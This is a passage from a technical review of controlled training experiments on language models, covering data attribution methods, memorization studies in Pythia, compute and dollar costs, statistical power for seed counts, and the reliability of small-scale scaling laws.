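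A more accurate method follows the whole training run instead of examining only the finished model. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and let $f$ be the model output of interest. For a set $R$ of removed examples, the prediction is

$$f(\text{without } R) \approx f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivatives take every training update into account. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that computing them for one output takes about as much computation as training the model, and that predictions made from them have been nearly perfect. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom emphasize that these predictions are about how one specific model would have changed, with its random choices fixed. A run with another seed could turn out differently.

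This method is a good substitute for retraining when researchers can repeat the original run exactly and want to compare the effects of many possible deletions on a few outputs. The computation required grows with the number of outputs. The formula also extrapolates from very small changes in the weights $w_i$, so it is riskier for a filter that removes a large part of the corpus. Ordinary influence estimates are better suited to identifying documents to remove or alter in a new run.

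### Using the training order as a control

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study memorization in Pythia without retraining models or using influence functions. They point out that influence functions assume a model has converged, so researchers cannot use them to study the middle of a run.

The method assumes that, without training on a group of sequences, the model's predictions of that group and of held-out text would have improved equally. It also assumes that training on the group has no effect before it happens. Pythia's random data order makes both assumptions plausible. The method still works if the held-out text is harder on average, because the first assumption only requires equal improvement.

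Lesci and colleagues treated all the text between two checkpoints as one group, as if the model had trained on it all at once, so their estimates are group averages and aren't reliable for a single sequence. The immediate effect of training on a group was strongest early in the run, when the learning rate was high, but much of it later disappeared. On average, the remaining effect leveled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on the text. Larger models retained more, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect. Speck and Shepard's experiment with a single passage fits this pattern, since their small models trained on the passage early and at the peak learning rate.

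To measure how training on a text affects a model's predictions of that text, as in a memorization study, researchers can compare sequences the model has trained on with sequences it has not. This comparison is an adequate substitute for a second run if the training order was random and an average effect is enough. It cannot replace the pronoun experiment, because gender bias is a property of the whole model and a single run contains no untreated version of the model for comparison.

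## What the experiments cost

Biderman and colleagues published the number of GPU hours each Pythia model took to train, and these figures can be used to estimate the computing time for many of the experiments described so far. One GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, so 32 processors running for a day use 768 GPU hours. The table gives their figures for Nvidia's A100 chip and the running times they imply.

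| Model | GPUs | A100 hours | Days of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 32 | 510 | 0.7 |
| 160M | 32 | 1,030 | 1.3 |
| 410M | 32 | 2,540 | 3.3 |
| 1B | 64 | 4,830 | 3.1 |
| 1.4B | 64 | 7,120 | 4.6 |
| 2.8B | 64 | 14,240 | 9.3 |
| 6.9B | 128 | 33,500 | 10.9 |
| 12B | 256 | 72,300 | 11.8 |
| One full set | | 136,070 | |

The two largest Pythia models account for 78% of the total GPU hours, and the three smallest account for 3%. Pythia's large batches shortened training but did not reduce the GPU hours. With the batch size OpenAI used for GPT-3, the 70M model could have used at most 4 GPUs, and training would have taken more than five days instead of 16 hours.

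EleutherAI trained both the standard and the deduplicated set twice, for a total of 544,280 GPU-hours. This total is probably too low. It is exactly four times the figure for one set, but the first version was trained without FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that greatly sped up the second version. The total also leaves out crashes and restarts, because it was calculated by multiplying the time per training step by the number of steps.

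### From hours to dollars

Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. That works out to $2.94 per A100 hour if they meant 25 copies of one full set of models, or $1.47 if they meant 25 copies of both the standard and deduplicated sets.

Newer chips do more work per hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run as

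$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU hour},$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $F$ is the most operations the chip can do per second, and $u$ is the share of that maximum that the run achieves. For runs in 2024 and 2025 they mostly assume Nvidia's H800, which can do $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a utilization of 15 to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. On these assumptions, a new copy of Pythia-12B would cost between $26,000 and $120,000, and 25 copies of the full set between $1.3 million and $6.2 million.

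Real projects can be much less efficient. By this formula, DataDecide's training compute of about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations should have taken 72,000 to 169,000 GPU-hours. It took about 820,000, or $1.2 to $2.5 million at the same prices, even though the H100s that Magnusson and colleagues used have the same peak speed as the H800. The project averaged 30 trillion operations per second per GPU, whereas the Pythia runs achieved 70 to 100 trillion on older A100s. Very small models often cannot keep a fast chip busy, which may explain part of the gap. Denain and Wu add that experiments generally use GPUs less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Researchers budgeting for a suite of small models should therefore time a few short runs instead of relying on the operation count.

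### How the bill multiplies

An experiment's training bill is roughly

$$\text{GPU hours} = \text{arms} \times \text{seeds} \times \sum_{\text{sizes}} \left(\text{hours per run} \times \text{tuning runs}\right),$$

where the tuning runs are the hyperparameter settings that researchers try at each size. Even an experiment with only small models can become expensive. Suppose a team compares one treatment with a control at Pythia's three smallest sizes, which take 4,080 hours together, and uses five seeds and four learning rates. The bill is $2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 4{,}080 = 163{,}200$ hours, more than a full set of Pythia models up to 12 billion parameters.

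The team can reduce the total by not training every combination of learning rate and seed. If it tests the four learning rates with one seed, then trains the other four seeds at the best rate, each arm needs eight runs per size instead of twenty, and the total falls to 65,280 hours. The drawback is that the chosen rate may have done best with the first seed partly by chance.

The next three calculations are illustrations based on published figures, and do not appear in the papers themselves.

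### First calculation: the pronoun swap

Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% of four Pythia models with altered pronouns, and also the last 21% of the 1.4B model. Full runs at those four sizes take $510 + 2{,}540 + 7{,}120 + 33{,}500 = 43{,}670$ hours. The branches therefore took

$$0.07 \times 43{,}670 + 0.21 \times 7{,}120 \approx 4{,}600 \text{ hours},$$

about a tenth of the cost of training four treated models from scratch. The control arm cost nothing extra in either case, because the original models already existed.

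Much of this saving disappears if the researchers want more seeds, because each new seed needs a new control run to branch from. With ten seeds at all four sizes, the 7% branches would take about 30,600 hours, but the nine additional sets of control runs would take 393,000. The total of about 424,000 hours is roughly half of the 830,000 that the experiment would take if the treated models were also trained from scratch. Late branching therefore saves a much larger share of the compute for groups that already have the controls.

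Once researchers have trained the controls, they can test further treatments with little additional compute. Each additional 7% branch at all four sizes would take about 3,100 hours per seed.

### Second calculation: how many seeds a two-point difference takes

Suppose that an altered corpus changes a test score by 2 percentage points, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is the upper figure that Magnusson and colleagues report for their 1B models. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance). If the treated and control runs have unrelated seeds, the number of runs per arm is

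$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 2^2}{2^2} \approx 16.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Training two arms of 16 runs each at the size of Pythia-1B would take $32 \times 4{,}830$, or about 155,000 hours. So testing one change at one model size would take more compute than training a full set of Pythia models.

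This estimate is only a guide, because DataDecide's 1B models trained on a third as many tokens as Pythia's. The standard deviation among DataDecide's models is also below 2 points for many corpora and tests, and $n$ is proportional to its square. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the researchers would need only about 4 runs per arm, so finding a less noisy test can save far more compute than improving the training code. Detecting a smaller difference of 1 point, with the standard deviation still at 2, would take 63 runs per arm.

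By the same formula, a smaller experiment with three runs per arm, as in DataDecide, and a standard deviation of 2 points has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4.6 points. A true difference of 3.2 points would reach significance only about half the time.

The existing PolyPythias runs can serve as the control arm at small sizes, so the controls need no new training. A researcher who adds ten treated runs at 410 million parameters uses 25,400 hours and can detect a difference of 1.25 standard deviations. Each further treated run improves sensitivity less, because there are still only ten controls. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation would take 37 treated runs, more than the 32 new runs in a balanced experiment.

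### Third calculation: pairing runs by seed

As in the MultiBERTs experiment, pairing each treated run with a control run cancels some of the chance variation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores within a pair. The number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2\,(1 - \rho)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to the same 2-point difference and 2-point standard deviation. The formula treats chance variation as known. The last column gives the number of runs needed if researchers must estimate that variation from the experiment. Having to estimate it matters most when there are few pairs.

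| Design | Runs per arm | A100 hours at Pythia-1B's price | Runs per arm if variation is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 16 | 154,560 | 17 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.5$ | 8 | 77,280 | 10 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.8$ | 4 | 38,640 | 6 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.9$ | 2 | 19,320 | 4 |

Pairing saves more runs when the paired models diverge less. For runs from scratch, it may save few. The seed variation measured in *Pre-training under infinite compute* implies a correlation of about 0.2 between runs that share only their starting weights, which would lower the requirement from 16 pairs to 13. That estimate is rough and is for loss, not test scores. Paired runs would also usually share most of their data order, which could raise the correlation.

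Late branches need less training, and they have less time to drift, so they should correlate more strongly with the control run. At Pythia-1B's scale, a control run and a branch over the last 7% take about 5,170 hours, compared with 9,660 for two full runs. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8, four such pairs are enough and take about 20,700 hours, less than a seventh of the time the unpaired design needs. But they measure only the effect of a late change, and researchers do not know $\rho$ in advance. It would be sensible to train a few pairs, estimate $\rho$, and then decide how many more to add.

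### Why cost grows with the square of model size

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training cost grew roughly in proportion to size. The 12B model has 171 times as many parameters as the 70M model and took 142 times as many GPU hours. In many other suites, larger models also train on more text. If the number of tokens is a fixed multiple $r$ of the number of parameters $P$, then $D = rP$ and

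$$C \approx 6PD = 6rP^2.$$

Doubling the model size then quadruples the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Their model sizes are powers of two, so the 1B model is exactly 8 times as large as the 134M model and takes $8^2 = 64$ times the compute.

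Pythia's small models used a lot of compute for their size by this standard. The 12B model trained on 25 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the 70M model would have needed 1.75 billion tokens and about 3 GPU hours instead of the 510 it used. But it would have been a much weaker model, and it would not have trained on the same text as the 12B. The suite was built so that its models would share the same training text.

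Under the quadratic rule, halving the model size allows four times as many runs on a fixed budget. If variation between seeds were the same at every size, this would halve the standard error of the comparison. In general, precision would improve by the same factor by which the models shrink. The more precise answer may not hold for larger models, however.

The same rule makes extensive tuning affordable. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers in a transformer, which keep the size of its internal signals under control. They tried between 128 and 512 hyperparameter settings for each design at each of three sizes:

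| Model size | Settings tried, both designs | Cost in 1B runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 639 | 0.01 |
| 34M | 640 | 0.6 |
| 134M | 256 | 4 |

All 1,535 runs together cost about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. Trying 128 settings for each of the two designs at 1 billion parameters would have taken 256 runs. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so many university groups could afford to train hundreds of them. The 134-million-parameter models account for most of the cost, even though they were the fewest, so researchers with less money would save the most by cutting runs at that size first.

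### Evaluating and storing thousands of checkpoints

Evaluating checkpoints takes compute on top of training. One set of Pythia models has 1,232 checkpoints, PolyPythias added about 7,000, and DataDecide has more than 30,000. To reduce this work, van der Wal and colleagues ran the PolyPythias benchmarks on only 27 of the 154 checkpoints in each run, choosing closely spaced steps early in training and every 10,000th step later. This cut the evaluation work to about a sixth, but it could miss a short-lived change late in training.

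Standard tests need little compute compared with a long training run. For a model with $P$ parameters, processing a token in a test takes about $2P$ operations, while training on it takes about $6P$. Running a 10-million-token set of tests on all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model therefore takes less than 0.2% of the operations used in training. The share is much larger for tiny models trained briefly. DataDecide's 4M models trained on 0.4 billion tokens, so running the same tests on 30 checkpoints would take about a quarter as many operations as training did.

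Memorization studies take more compute because researchers test the model on its training text. Pythia's memorization test uses the first 64 tokens of each of 146 million sequences, or 9.4 billion tokens. Testing one checkpoint takes about 1% of the operations used to train the model, and testing all 154 checkpoints would take about 1.6 times as many operations as training. Generating text one token at a time also uses GPUs less efficiently than training does, so the difference in GPU time could be larger than these operation counts suggest.

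Model weights are cheap to store, but the optimizer data needed to resume a run costs more. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of all the checkpoints in both Pythia sets take about 15 terabytes. Saving the optimizer data too, at 12 bytes per parameter, would add about 91 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, the weights would cost about $300 a month and the optimizer data about $1,800. The new PolyPythias checkpoints need less than 2 terabytes because the models are small.

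Given these figures, a group that expects others to run late-change experiments could compromise by saving the optimizer state at a few chosen steps, such as those with 7% and 21% of training left, instead of at every checkpoint or only the last. Without these saved states, an outsider would have to repeat most of the run to branch from it exactly.

### Experiments in company budgets

AI companies face the same costs on a larger scale, and spend more on experiments and other research than on the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute spending went to final training runs:

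| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs with the formula above. They included models released up to one quarter after the spending period because companies pay for research months before a release. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate.

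The exact shares spent on final runs are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending mainly covers services bought from other firms and leaves out research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. But none of these uncertainties is likely to make final runs the larger part of the budget.

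The companies spent the remaining money on experiments, but also on generating synthetic training data and on models they never released. Some of the experiments must have compared models trained with different data or settings, but the accounts do not show how many were controlled or how many seeds they used.

Lourie and colleagues write that experiments now dominate the cost of developing a model, citing Denain and Wu and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). The second source is less direct evidence because it combines the costs of experiments and final training, but it also shows how much is spent on staff. With equity included, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs for the models examined in detail, computing hardware for 47 to 64%, and energy for 2 to 6%. A controlled suite also needs people to prepare the corpora, restart failed runs and check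 the results, and published GPU hours do not include their pay.

Company budgets are far larger than public ones. OpenAI spent enough on research compute in 2024 to pay 500 times over for the 25-seed version of Pythia that Biderman and colleagues could not afford. Even MiniMax spent about $109 million on research compute, excluding final runs, which is at least 40 times what DataDecide would cost at Denain and Wu's prices.

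## Whether size or poor tuning explains failures to transfer

Small models make controlled experiments affordable, but many researchers doubt that the results apply to larger ones. Many consider scaling laws unreliable when they are fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues replied that poor tuning is usually the cause. They found that small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, and that few researchers search widely enough to find good settings for them. If they are right, a prediction from a 30-million-parameter model may fail more because of a poorly chosen learning rate than because the model is small.

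### The scaling-law formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The most widely used version comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(P, D) = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents determine how quickly these terms shrink as $P$ and $D$ grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 19%. Researchers train models of several sizes on different amounts of text, estimate the five constants, and then use the formula to predict the loss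 for larger values of $P$ and $D$.

With a fixed budget of $C \approx 6PD$ operations, a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when $\alpha A/P^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, which gives

$$P \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

The formula describes the lowest loss training can reach at each model size, and a badly tuned run ends with a higher loss. If small models end up further above their lowest reachable loss than large ones do, the fitted curve will be too steep and its predicted losses for large models will be too low.

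### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known evidence against small models is a disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. Under the first rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Under the second, it should have 3.2 times as much of each. The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on.

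Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap between the two studies' exponents to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model's parameters, and worked mostly at small scale. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under the same conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

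Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the gap in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two corpora, starting with settings like Kaplan's and correcting them in stages. The table shows the exponent for the best model size at each stage.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
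|---|---|---|
| Settings like Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the learning-rate warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their figure for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

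Leaving out the output layer understated the computation by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size, which was longer than the ideal training run for some small models. Every model also used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so the small ones were updated only a few hundred times. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay, but it had little effect on the exponent.

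Counting explains a little under half of the total change, and training settings explain the rest. All these problems are worse in small models, and small-scale results did mislead people. But once Porian and colleagues corrected the problems, models of the same sizes gave almost exactly Hoffmann's exponent.

### What the survey found about models under 100 million parameters

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results. Only 19 came with analysis code. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that scaling laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

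The survey by Li and colleagues tested this more narrowly. They trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the formula with and without those above about 100 million. Excluding the larger models greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters. However, only 8 of the 74 combinations of model size and training length used models above that size, so a few points had a large influence on the full fit.

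The small models also had some of the problems that Porian and colleagues had identified. All the models used batches of about a million tokens and a 50-step warm-up. The shortest runs at 12 and 17 million parameters lasted 100 steps, so the learning rate was still rising for the first half of training. The shift in the predicted ratio could therefore come from these settings, from the narrower range of sizes, or from a real effect of model size.

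Li and colleagues also found that the best learning rate fell from 0.004 for their 12-million-parameter models to 0.001 for the 1-billion-parameter model. They still advise using a fixed rate or setting it by a formula rather than tuning it separately at each size, because choosing the best rate from their search made the fitted laws less stable. They suspect that the rates they tried were too far apart, so that each model missed its true optimum by a different amount.

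This advice seems to conflict with that of Lourie and colleagues, but both may be right, because a search can add more noise than it removes if it is coarse and can remove most of the noise if it is thorough.

### Four settings or 256

Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size they randomly sampled the learning rate, batch size, warm-up, weight decay and three other hyperparameters.

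No scaling law was visible with 4 settings per size, and the results with 16 were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 settings, a law was clearly visible, but it predicted larger models poorly. The predictions were accurate only with 256 settings.

Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This is compatible with Porian's results, because changing the count can alter the recommended model size without spoiling the loss predictions. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared error at 268 million parameters by 98%, but the law was recognizable even without this step.

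Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Even getting within 0.1 bits is not enough for an accurate law, since the best law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits.

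The number of hyperparameters that matter also falls. Near the best settings, the loss behaves roughly like the bottom of a bowl, rising with the square of the distance from the lowest point. Some directions are so flat that changes along them make almost no difference. Lourie and colleagues call the number of steep directions the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, and found that it drops to about one as models grow. If random variation between runs is negligible, the expected gap between the best of $M$ random settings and the true optimum shrinks as

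$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}.$$

They calculate that a result that takes 100 runs when $\gamma$ is 2 takes about 14 when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 860 when $\gamma$ is 3.

Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates from a ten-thousandfold range, which was bound to produce many poor settings. A researcher who starts near good settings should need to try fewer than 256. But such settings often come from larger models, and the best learning rate for a model with a billion parameters may be several times too low for one with 12 million.

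Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) had already reported the need for tuning in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*. They studied models with as few as 10,000 parameters on nine language tasks and found scaling laws for some of the tasks, but only after careful tuning and repeated runs, which offset part of the savings from using small models.

### A test on normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues ran their comparison of two placements for the normalization layers to show that small experiments can settle a real design question. Let $x$ be the signal entering an attention or feedforward part $F$. The two designs compute

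$$\text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which made training difficult. Researchers proposed pre-norm in 2018, but an influential 2019 study found that post-norm worked better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. A theoretical analysis largely settled the question in 2020 by showing that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

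Lourie and colleagues compared the designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using four checks.

| Check | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search get close to the best settings? | Yes | Yes, but fewer runs came close |
| Are larger models easier to tune? | Clearly | Only slightly |
| Do models with equal loss have similar abilities? | Yes | Yes, on the same trend as pre-norm |
| Does a law fitted to the two smaller sizes predict the largest? | Very well | Reasonably well |

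The first check uses the bowl shape described above, which implies a particular distribution of losses among the best runs of a random search. If the results do not follow that distribution, the search has probably missed the optimum. The second check matters because the method relies on tuning small models thoroughly and then scaling up with little further tuning. Post-norm did poorly on it, with many of its larger runs still clustering around a loss well above the best.

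The third check compares loss with accuracy on tests that small models can partly do, such as easy science questions. If the relationship between loss and accuracy had differed between the two designs, a lower loss would not have shown which was more capable. In the fourth check, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each design's results at 4 and 34 million parameters and compared the law's predictions with the results at 134 million.

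Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested and was easier to tune throughout. Unequal tuning effort cannot explain its lead, because the search covered about 512 post-norm settings at each of the two smaller sizes and only 128 pre-norm settings. The paper therefore recommends pre-norm, which is also the standard choice today.

This is encouraging, but they knew the accepted answer before they began. Also, when they let each design have its own $E$, the fitted curves crossed, and post-norm was predicted to do better at large enough sizes beyond those tested. When both designs shared the same $E$, pre-norm stayed ahead. They used judgment as well as curve fitting in favoring pre-norm, because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune.

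### Why extrapolation still fails far from the data

The crossing curves illustrate a problem that tuning does not solve. Small models are still far from the lowest possible loss, so their results contain little information about $E$, but $E$ makes up most of the predicted loss for much larger models.

Consider two invented laws for models that start at 4 million parameters, with $x$ as the number of times larger a model is:

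$$L_1 = 0.5 + x^{-0.2}, \qquad L_2 = 0.7 + 0.8\,x^{-0.266}.$$

| Parameters | Loss under $L_1$ | Loss under $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 8 million | 1.371 | 1.365 |
| 17 million | 1.258 | 1.253 |
| 34 million | 1.160 | 1.160 |
| 268 million | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| 1 billion | 0.830 | 0.883 |

Up to 34 million parameters, the laws differ by at most 0.006, which slightly imperfect tuning could easily hide. At 1 billion parameters, they differ by 0.053.

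Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing when they fitted laws to independent samples of their own runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, and their estimates of $E$ varied widely. Predictions from 34 to 268 million parameters, a factor of eight, worked well, but the researchers advise against extrapolating much further to choose between designs.

Even if $E$ were known, errors would still grow the further one extrapolates. Suppose one fits a straight line to the logarithms of the losses at four equally spaced sizes, such as 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. By the formula in their appendix, an error at the largest size causes an equal error in the prediction one doubling beyond it, and an error 2.2 times as large five doublings beyond it, at about 1 billion parameters. An error at the smallest size causes an error 1.7 times as large at 1 billion, with the opposite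 sign. So if poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 1% higher than it should be, the predicted loss at 1 billion will be about 1.7% too low.

### When equal loss means equal ability

All of this concerns loss, but people usually care about what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' losses on different datasets and tasks. The training data determined how one loss related to another. Model size, optimizer settings and tokenizer generally had little influence, and so did the choice between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a very different architecture.

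If the training data is fixed, two models with the same loss should have similar abilities. A researcher can compare architectures by how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, without predicting which abilities come with that loss.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports exceptions to this rule, in which larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. Small models rarely get that close, so the third check in the normalization study could miss a difference that appears in larger ones.

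Equal loss does not reliably mean equal downstream performance when models are trained on different data. Their losses are comparable only if measured on the same validation text, and the choice of text can change which training corpus looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, showed this with models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, models with equal loss did equally well on HellaSwag, regardless of training corpus. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models looked much better than RedPajama models with equal loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, and C4 looked better when they measured it on code.

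Predicting test scores directly is also difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from the same earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

The 39% figure applies to one set of models and tasks, and the pattern for a given task can change with the setup. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in DataDecide, which used more answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend over the earlier study's wider range of losses but not in the DataDecide checkpoints that Lourie, Hu and Cho tested, apparently because the checkpoints' range was too narrow.

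For these reasons, Lourie and colleagues limit their 2026 method to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed. This excludes the most common kind of counterfactual training experiment, which changes the data, for example by swapping pronouns, removing a grammatical construction, deduplicating a corpus or leaving out Reddit.

Small experiments on training data can still be informative, but researchers have to measure the outcome they care about instead of assuming that models with equal loss have equal ability. DataDecide ranked corpora by test scores, and the rankings from its 150-million-parameter models matched those from its 1-billion-parameter models on about 80% of corpus pairs. Misra and Mahowald tested whether their models accepted a construction that had been filtered out of the training data.

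Poor tuning can also cause failures to transfer. Wang and colleagues object to the usual practice of training a small model on each corpus with identical settings, because the best settings depend on the data. Since a developer will eventually tune the large run for the chosen corpus, they argue that small experiments should try to find the corpus that would do best after its own tuning. Tuning for every corpus takes a lot of compute, so they propose using lower learning rates for the small models. In tests on 23 ways of preparing data, this made the small experiments much more reliable.

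### What one recipe does to a suite

A suite that uses one recipe at every size makes the models easy to compare, but the recipe may suit some sizes better than others. If it suits large models better, the suite will exaggerate the benefit of size. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same poor settings.

Pythia avoids some of the mistakes in Kaplan's experiments. Its larger models use lower learning rates, and even its smallest model trains for 143,000 steps, which is enough despite the large batches. But the learning rates largely follow GPT-3's and were not chosen by a search at each size, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the 70M and 12B models comes from tuning.

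Comparing a treated model with a control model of the same size is safer than comparing effects across sizes, because both models use the same settings. The result is valid for those settings, although the effect might differ under better ones. By contrast, if removing some text harms a 1B model but not a 70M model, the smaller model may lack the capacity to use that text, or it may have been too poorly tuned to learn from it.

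Researchers can test for poor tuning by repeating the small experiment at other learning rates. For Pythia-70M, each additional run takes about 510 A100 hours, and a full test needs a treated run and a control at each rate. If the effect is still absent at every reasonable rate, poor tuning is a less likely explanation.

People building a new suite could instead tune the learning rate and batch size on small models, then use the results in a published formula to set both for every model size. Porian and colleagues did this, and estimated that tuning models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough. That search would have taken $1.44 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Pythia-12B. But their formulas are for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and may not suit Pythia's smallest model, which was trained on 4,300 per parameter.

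Tuning each size also gives up some of the control that makes Pythia useful. Training small models with smaller batches means more updates on the same text, so checkpoints from different sizes can match in tokens or in updates but not both. Using one batch size may be better for studying when abilities appear during training, while tuning each size is more useful for predicting larger models.

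## Which effects of an intervention persist as models grow

The same change to the training data can affect small and large models differently, even when both are well tuned. A small experiment may correctly predict the sign of the effect on a larger model but not its magnitude. Even if it predicts both, different mechanisms may produce the effect in the two models. A developer choosing between two corpora usually needs only the sign. Someone estimating how much leaked test questions inflate a score needs the magnitude, and a researcher who studies the inside of a small model to explain a large one needs the mechanism to be the same in both.

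### Frequent and rare numbers in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues gave the deduplicated Pythia models multiplication questions in which the first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. They counted how often each first number had appeared in the training text, then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of these numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points at the end of training, by the number of worked examples in the prompt.

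| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 15.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 2.8B | 4.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| 12B | 42.2 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

With four examples in the prompt, the gap jumps between the 1B and 2.8B models. Biderman and colleagues found a similar pattern on trivia questions and called the influence of term frequency an emergent property of larger models. But the threshold depends on the prompt, because with no examples the 2.8B model has the smallest gap in the table and only the 12B model has a large one.

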